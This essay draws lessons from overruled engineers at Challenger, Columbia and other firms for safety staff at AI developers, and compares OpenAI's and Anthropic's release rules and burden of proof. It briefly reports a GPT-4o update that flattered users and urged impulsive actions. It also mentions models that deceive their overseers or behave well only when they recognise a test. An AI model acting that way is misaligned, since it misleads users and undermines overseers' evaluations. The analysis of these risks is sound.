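# Lessons from overruled industrial engineers for safety staff at AI developers

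## Who the overruled engineers were, and what AI safety staff do

A company's engineers and scientists are often the first to learn that one of its products is dangerous. In several well-documented cases they warned their managers, who went ahead anyway. The best known is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986; others concern cigarettes, industrial chemicals and social media. In recent years similar disputes have arisen at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety staff at these companies test models, assess the risks they pose or design safeguards. The older cases may hold lessons for these staff, but only where an AI company works like the older firms in the relevant respect, so each pattern needs to be checked separately.

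### The four groups of cases

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the rocket joints. Thiokol's executives backed them at first but reversed the recommendation after NASA managers objected. Challenger exploded shortly after liftoff and its crew of seven died. The Public's Radio, an American public broadcaster, carried a detailed account forty years later, based partly on interviews with the engineers.

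In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at the cigarette maker Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a substance may be addictive. The company stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Most of the public first heard of the work in 1994, when both men testified to Congress.

3M made fluorinated chemicals for products such as stain repellents and firefighting foam. Its scientists found one of them, PFOS, in the blood of people who had no connection with its factories. Richard Purdy, an environmental scientist at 3M, resigned in protest in 1999. The following year, the company announced it would stop making PFOS.

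Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, studied how its platforms affected users, and some of their findings pointed to harm, such as worse body image among teenage girls on Instagram. Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to regulators and the press in 2021. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, credits her with influencing the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act.

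Unlike the other cases, Challenger involved a single decision with a deadline the next morning, and everyone could see the result within minutes of launch. The tobacco, chemical and social-media disputes ran for years, over harms that outsiders could hardly see. AI companies frequently make product release decisions on specific dates, as in the Challenger case, but the harms may be slow or hard to trace, as in the other disputes.

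### How an AI developer decides on a release

A release decision is a decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. Internal use counts because a capable model can cause trouble inside the company too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

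The process begins with training. A neural network learns from very large amounts of text and other data, and the developer then improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a check at this stage, with structured safety documentation required to continue any reinforcement-learning run on the company's most advanced models.

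Staff then run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The choice of tests depends on the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities to look for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Staff run automated tests with preset warning levels. If the results leave doubt, they can add slower work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies by outside specialists.

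The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the protections insufficient. The chief executive or a designee receives the group's recommendation, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

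The group's position is limited. According to the appendix on decision-making, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it. In OpenAI's wording, the group lacks the ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company determines what is acceptable. When a model launches, OpenAI publishes the main findings in a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards, so outsiders usually read the evidence after the decision.

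Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), staff experts draft a Risk Report that covers the company's models together, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, but Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

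Most safety staff therefore work two steps away from the decision. They produce the evidence, a senior group or officer interprets it, and an executive decides. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a partial exception because that person shares the decision. Few other companies describe anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% under an earlier version of its policy. The study measured written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

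Safety staff who only advise can still influence a company's decisions. The people who run OpenAI's tests have no veto, but test results changed the company's plans in 2026. That August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and that stronger safeguards were needed.

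It is not settled who runs those tests. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In November, OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workplace on its premises (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

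### Overruled, ignored, silenced, punished

Accounts of these disputes often use "overruled", "ignored", "silenced" and "retaliated against" loosely, although each calls for a different remedy. A manager with the authority to act overrules an employee by hearing the advice and deciding against it. A warning is ignored if it never reaches anyone with that authority, or if it does and that person makes no decision. Silencing means preventing someone from telling others, whether by an order, a contract or a threat. Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern. The employee has to show that the concern was the reason for the punishment, which is usually hard because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a demotion.

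According to The Public's Radio, Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers and their supervisor, who had objected to launching in the cold. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, later told the presidential commission that they had not known of the objection, so the warning went ignored at that level. After the accident, Thiokol ordered the engineers not to talk publicly about it, but two of them spoke to reporters anonymously. Allan McDonald, the supervisor, told the commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching in such cold, and the company demoted him. It relented after members of Congress threatened to bar it from NASA contracts if it punished the engineers for speaking out.

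Overruling is the least clearly wrong of these, because someone has to weigh technical advice against other considerations, and advisers make mistakes. An executive who reads the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to delay a model and releases it anyway has overruled the group and can be held accountable for the choice. Holding anyone accountable is harder if the leadership decides without the group, or if a worrying result is left out of the Capabilities Report, because nobody with authority has had to respond to the warning.

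### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, introduced the usual terms for what a dissatisfied member of an organisation can do. "Exit" means leaving, and "voice" means trying to change the organisation from within. Voice includes a memo to one's manager, and Hirschman also counted appeals to a higher authority and attempts to rouse public opinion. People who can easily find another job have less reason to keep up an unpleasant argument, but a manager who fears losing them has more reason to listen. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that makes people stay and argue longer than they otherwise would.

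Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, used voice when he wrote a memo six months before the launch warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Purdy, at 3M, eventually chose exit. Insiders at technology companies usually seem to start with voice inside the firm. Of the six cases of named whistleblowers that AIWI has published, it lists four as starting with internal channels before moving to regulators or the public. It lists the other two, Haugen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, under external channels only. These cases can't be used to estimate how often internal voice works, because AIWI picked them from more than seventy instances of whistleblowing, and an employee whose manager took the warning seriously would have had little reason to become a whistleblower.

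### Testing whether a pattern transfers

A dispute at an AI company can outwardly resemble Challenger but have quite different causes. A pattern from an older case transfers to AI companies when the mechanism that produced it is also at work there. Testing this means naming the mechanism, listing the conditions it needs, and checking whether AI companies meet them.

The launch director did not know that the engineers had objected. This is a fairly easy case to test, because much of the evidence is in written procedures. Each level passed a verdict upwards and left out the disagreement behind it. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who supervised Thiokol's work, told the launch team only that the boosters were ready, and at the time nobody expected more of them. This can happen only if the person who decides depends on others for the evidence, someone in between condenses it,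 no working rule makes that go-between report dissent, and the dissenters have no other route to the top.

OpenAI meets the first two conditions. Staff compile a report, a committee draws a recommendation from it, and the chief executive receives that recommendation. Where the committee needs a final decision, its chair makes it. On the duty to report dissent, OpenAI's framework requires the committee to give its reasons and mention applicable risks, but doesn't explicitly require it to pass on a minority view. OpenAI meets the last condition only in part. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework or concerns about how the company carries it out. Reporting is less obviously useful to an employee who thinks the company followed its rules but reached the wrong conclusion.

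The condition about dissent is weaker at Anthropic, at least on paper, because internal comments go with the Risk Report to the two people who decide, and afterwards to the board and the trust. But this procedure is tied to the periodic report, so a model released between reports need not go through it. The mechanism therefore largely applies to OpenAI, and applies to Anthropic in a milder form.

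It is uncertain how much a written rule would help. After Challenger, NASA changed its launch procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and investigators again partly blamed organisational barriers that had blocked safety information and differences of opinion.

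## How the burden of proof was reversed before Challenger

The engineers' own company withdrew their objection before it could reach the launch director. This happened in a single evening, during which the discussion moved from whether the boosters were safe to whether anyone could show that they were unsafe. Most of what outsiders know about that evening comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

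### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

High crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA reset the launch for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight and about 26°F at launch. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, called the engineers together on the afternoon of the 27th, and they told him that this was far colder than anything they had data for. McDonald, the supervisor who later testified about the objection, was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. He arranged a call with NASA and asked that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, take part, because he wanted this to be an engineering decision rather than one for programme managers.

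In a call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. The main teleconference began at 8:45 and linked more than thirty people in Utah, at Kennedy and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their fourteen charts. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

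Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's position but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy then went through the data and called them inconclusive. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He later could not remember when he said this and doubted that anyone in Utah heard it.

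Kilminster asked for a five-minute caucus off the line, which lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah operation, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson walked over to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior managers in the room made the decision without the engineers. Mason and Lund remembered this last stage as a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgment call. Boisjoly remembered that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching before or during the caucus.

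At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Mulloy's superior asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to Boisjoly, NASA accepted this recommendation without any of the probing questions it had asked about the earlier one. On the page he signed, Kilminster acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that colder rings would take longer to seat and that more gas might get past the first ring. He argued for launching partly on the grounds that the temperature data were "not conclusive" and that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

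### What Boisjoly and Thompson could show

Each booster was a stack of segments, with a primary O-ring and a backup sealing each joint. At ignition the pressure inside bent the joint and opened a gap, which the rings had to fill within a fraction of a second. If they were too slow, hot gas would blow past them (engineers called this blow-by) and could burn through the joint. Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. According to one of his charts, the backup ring would very probably seal if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds, but very probably would not after 330 milliseconds. He feared that cold would slow the primary ring so much that it failed after the backup could no longer seal.

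The evidence on temperature was limited, and some of it contradicted the rest. The table combines Boisjoly's account with a 2002 paper he wrote with Robison, Hoeker and Young.

| Evidence | O-ring temperature | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight of January 1985 | 53°F | Jet-black grease between the rings, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees | A single flight |
| Flight of October 1985 | 75°F | Grey grease over an arc of 30 to 40 degrees | Showed that gas could leak in warm weather too |
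| Thompson's bench test, with a ring squeezed between plates that then moved apart | 100°F, 75°F and 50°F | Ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for over ten minutes at 50°F | No hot gas to push the ring into place |
| Four motors fired on the ground | 47–52°F | No blow-by | Workers had repaired the protective putty in the joints before firing |
| Small-scale gas test | 30°F | No leak | Used a solid metal block that did not flex as the real joint did |

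NASA's managers asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had no probability of failure and no measurement of how a ring would behave at 29°F, the temperature his colleagues had calculated for the morning. He told them he had been trying to get more data since October. He could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". When someone pointed out that gas had also leaked at 75°F, he replied, correctly, that the leak on the colder flight was far worse, but he was comparing only two flights.

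The engineers also argued for less than they seem to have believed. Robison and colleagues think the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the fault. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, so they could no longer make that case. Instead they had to name a minimum launch temperature, and they chose the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. A leak at 75°F then looked like evidence against them, although on their broader view it was another reason to stop flying.

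### Which way an inconclusive answer counts

Reversing the burden of proof means requiring proof that an action is unsafe instead of proof that it is safe. It is easiest to detect by looking at what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. At NASA readiness reviews, those who wanted to launch normally had to show that it was safe, so inconclusive data meant no launch. On 27 January, Mulloy argued against the engineers by calling the data inconclusive, and Kilminster then used the same point to support launching.

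The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, can stay the same when the burden of proof is reversed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which looked back at Challenger, concluded that managers held the Thiokol engineers to NASA's usual quantitative standard. But the engineers now had to meet it to show that the flight was unsafe.

The burden of proof shifted without any announcement. Lund told the Rogers Commission that in all his previous dealings with Marshall, he had to defend his readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he recognised the change only several days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved this. Five of the six such joints on Challenger's boosters held, so a "proof" that the joints would fail would have been wrong about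 most of them.

Some of those on the call dispute that the burden of proof was reversed. Brian Russell of Thiokol said the discussion felt to him very much like a normal readiness review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues, who quote both men, reply that the boosters were about to fire below their certified temperature limit of 40°F. They argue that NASA could have thought this safe only by presuming the flight would succeed unless the engineers showed it would fail. That seems logically right to me.

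 Hardy may still have been sincere, since a manager who presumes that a flight is safe won't feel that he is accepting extra risk.

The commission wrote of a reversal only for another hazard that morning, the ice that had formed on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go at ignition. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president for engineering, recalled telling NASA that "we cannot prove it is safe", although NASA normally asked the company for that proof. NASA went ahead with the launch, and the commission found that it appeared to be making a contractor prove that launching was unsafe. The commission also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that ice did not cause the accident. On the O-rings, it formally found that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The case that the burden of proof was also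 reversed in the O-ring decision rests mainly on what Lund and Boisjoly said.

Asking an objector for evidence reverses the burden of proof only when a failure to provide it counts as permission to proceed. Hardy described penetrating questions as normal, and Boisjoly told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide.

The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, is different again. It usually holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. It is a general view about where the burden of proof should lie, whereas a reversal departs from a rule an organisation already has. Someone who thinks the principle makes societies too timid could still object to what happened at Thiokol, because NASA had long required its contractors to prove they were ready, and nobody on the call argued for dropping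 that requirement.

### Why a small probability can be reason enough to stop

Let C be the loss from a delay, L the loss from an accident, and p the probability that launching now will cause an accident. If waiting removes the danger, launching has an expected loss of p × L, and waiting has a loss of C. Launching is better only if p × L is less than C, so p must be below C/L.

Suppose an accident would be a thousand times as bad as a delay. Launching then makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%. An engineer who puts that chance at 1% expects the flight to succeed and could not prove that failure is likely, yet the risk is ten times the limit. Asking the engineer to prove that the flight will fail is therefore a poor test of whether to launch.

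If waiting reduces the probability of disaster from p to q without eliminating it, launching makes sense only if the expected loss that waiting would prevent, (p − q) × L, is less than the loss from the delay, C. With his remark about April, Mulloy was in effect arguing that C was larger than it looked, because a standing 53°F rule could have held up winter launches for months. That is a reasonable objection to a permanent rule, but NASA could have waited for warmer weather this time without adopting one.

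Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated p from the records of 23 earlier launches. They used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By those estimates, waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. If L is a thousand times C, that reduction is worth 110 times C. Even if L were only ten times C, waiting would have been slightly better.

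The 13% depends heavily on assumptions. A similar calculation in the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows where they come in. It breaks a disaster into steps:

- At 31°F, hot gas erodes a given primary ring with a probability of 0.95. The coldest earlier flight had been 22 degrees warmer, so the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.
- Gas then blows past the eroded ring with a probability of 0.29, based on 7 cases out of 24.
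- The gas goes on to erode the backup ring with a probability of 0.29, based on 2 cases out of 7.
- The eroded backup ring fails. No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the flight data gave no estimate for this step, and the council left it to engineering judgment.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives about 8% per joint. If the six joints are independent, an overall figure of 13% implies a probability of roughly 30% for the last step. The two calculations do not confirm each other, because Hoadley sat on the committee that produced the review containing the worked example, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

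Still, the guess would have to be very wrong to change the decision. To bring the total risk below 0.1%, an eroded backup ring would have to hold about 998 times in 1,000, and the flight record contained two such cases. Kilminster's page nevertheless relied on the backup ring. Since December 1982, NASA had classified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but managers at both organisations continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

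### Whether the engineers' charts were to blame

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers for failing to make their case. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that none of their charts compared temperature with damage for all the earlier flights. The charts gave temperatures for only two of those flights and left out the undamaged ones, which were needed to judge whether cold mattered. Tufte drew the scatterplot he thought the engineers should have shown, with damage rising as temperature fell. He wrote that if they had shown it, "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold.

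Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers did not have the data to draw Tufte's chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and much other information, and received none of it. Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong things. His vertical axis combined several kinds of damage into one score, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. His horizontal axis mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which could differ by more than ten degrees. On the January 1985 flight, for example, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at 53°F.

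Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, but his point about missing data is strong, and Tufte's charge of incompetence depends on the engineers having had the figures. Tufte's statistical point still holds. Dalal and colleagues found their temperature effect by including the undamaged flights, and Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation could have been better. The dispute doesn't address who should have borne the consequences of the missing data. Under NASA's normal rule, missing temperature records would have weakened the case for launching in the cold, but that night they weakened the case of the engineers, who had asked for them four months earlier.

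### Whether the managers broke the rules

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed their own rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and that this made the disaster so troubling. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had examined each new case of O-ring damage, judged it tolerable and flown again, until damage that the design was never meant to allow came to seem normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

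Much of the testimony fits her account. Mulloy said that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, so nobody needed a waiver, and that he and Thiokol had settled the matter at the proper level. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that there was no procedure for reopening a risk assessment the night before a launch, so people followed their habits from readiness reviews. Engineers who still objected after the caucus stayed silent partly because they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide.

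Boisjoly thought the managers had broken the most important rule. He wrote that NASA had always made contractors prove it was safe to fly, so Mulloy's judgment that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, testified that its requirements called for critical problems to be reported to him, and this one was not. The managers seem to have followed the rules on sign-offs and reporting lines more faithfully than the rule on the burden of proof.

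Vaughan's account explains where the presumption of safety came from. Each approval had rested on incomplete tests, but together the approvals became the official position, which anyone with doubts had to overturn. The burden of proof could be reversed without any manager intending it, as long as there was a record of apparent success, a gap in the data and a person with authority who expected the objector to fill it. Thiokol also found it harder to refuse NASA because it depended on NASA as a customer.

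### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Their software, which was not designed for debris of that size, predicted damage deeper than the protective tiles, but the engineers thought it overstated the harm. They wanted photographs of the wing to reduce the uncertainty.

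Managers asked the Columbia engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the photographs, without explaining how. Only the photographs could have established that need. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, "a reversal of the usual requirement". These managers had less excuse than the Challenger managers in 1986, because the engineers were asking for information rather than a delay. Requesting photographs was a small burden compared with losing a crew, so even a slight chance of serious damage would have justified it, provided that something could still have been done to help the astronauts.

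Thiokol's executives heard their engineers before overruling them, but in 2003 nobody with authority properly considered the team's request. Managers had turned down earlier inquiries from other staff, and the team assumed its own request had been refused too. Some members told investigators they had feared ridicule if they pressed the point. When the team presented its analysis, it left out a slide on the need for better images. The manager who passed the findings on to the mission's leaders gave them a short spoken summary that omitted the uncertainties.

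## Who has to prove what when an AI model is released

AI developers have no burden-of-proof rule as old or as widely shared as NASA's. Each company writes its own safety framework, revises it as its models improve, and largely judges its own compliance. Even so, looking at what a company does when the evidence is inconclusive works as a check here, as it did for NASA.

### Three rules for inconclusive evidence

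Safety frameworks deal with inconclusive evidence in three main ways.

| Rule | What someone has to show | What the company does if nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | The model has crossed a danger threshold | Releases it with ordinary safeguards |
| Rule-out rule | The model is below the threshold | Releases it with stronger safeguards |
| Safety-case rule | The model, with its safeguards, is safe enough | Holds it back |

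A threshold rule lets the company go ahead unless someone establishes the danger, which is much how Mulloy and Kilminster treated doubt. A rule-out rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do without stronger safeguards. The company can accept this fairly easily, since it pays for the safeguards and still has a product to sell, but the rule depends on having safeguards that work. A company can add filters to a finished model to block questions about weapons, but it has no equally simple safeguard against a model that deceives the people it works for.

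Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers usually argue in a safety case that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. The third is weaker if the model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

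### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 combines two of these rules. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Someone therefore has to establish that the model has reached High, and then those who want to release it have to show that the safeguards are good enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, says the Safety Advisory Group asks whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", which rightly requires evidence of safety rather than of danger. But the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported.

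In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a stricter rule. It imposed its tightest security on work with Astra once it had determined that the model "may" have Critical cyber capabilities, weeks before concluding that it did. OpenAI also described a new rule for the system that monitors its models during training and testing. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. When in doubt, they should stop, as people were supposed to at NASA. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

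The following month OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering its most advanced training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how they are meant to work. A colleague writes a dissent report on flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Those who want to train the model must therefore persuade every reviewer. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, and they cover training, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations about releases.

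Google DeepMind's framework, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* quoted it in 2025, sets alert thresholds on its tests. When a model reaches one, "the response plan will be reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies". This resembles OpenAI's arrangement, which also requires approval after a model reaches a threshold. The passage does not specify what the plan must demonstrate before those bodies approve it.

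Anthropic moved towards a safety-case rule and then made it conditional. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The version in force from May 2025 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

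The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it promises to do itself. It recommends a safety-case rule under which, at each threshold, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

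Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. The promise does not apply if the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. The company can still pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so, but an employee who wants such a pause has no rule to invoke.

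Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post argued that the change was "massive" because the old policy had been presented as unconditional. Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never secure, but the commenter's point seems more important for safety staff. An employee who could once point to a sentence that required a pause now usually has to argue for one.

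Anthropic must now state in each Risk Report whether it believes that the benefits justify the risks, and why. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution to that risk looks small beside that of competitors' models. Critics can examine this reasoning, but the company can go ahead without convincing them.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt wrong

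On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed this to the combined effect of several changes. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so adding the ratings probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

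OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch.

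The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The good metrics had created a presumption in favour of release, and the testers' unease was too vague to overcome it. But none of those metrics measured sycophancy, so they were poor evidence that the testers were wrong. Boisjoly had a similar difficulty when NASA asked him to quantify his concern. The cases differ because OpenAI does not report that any tester asked it to stop the launch, and OpenAI could undo its decision within days. This account also comes from OpenAI itself.

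OpenAI then changed its rule. Before the incident, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when user tests looked good. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a tester with a well-founded worry but no numbers to support it should have more influence over a launch decision than in April 2025.

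### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In May 2025, Anthropic had inconclusive evidence about a much more serious danger. It had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. Anthropic released the model with its stronger ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what users can ask and receive, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model.

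The rule-out rule worked as intended here, because uncertainty led to more protection. But on 14 May Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be correct, but a rule that requires stronger safeguards when there is doubt is less useful to an objector if the company can redefine those safeguards in the same month.

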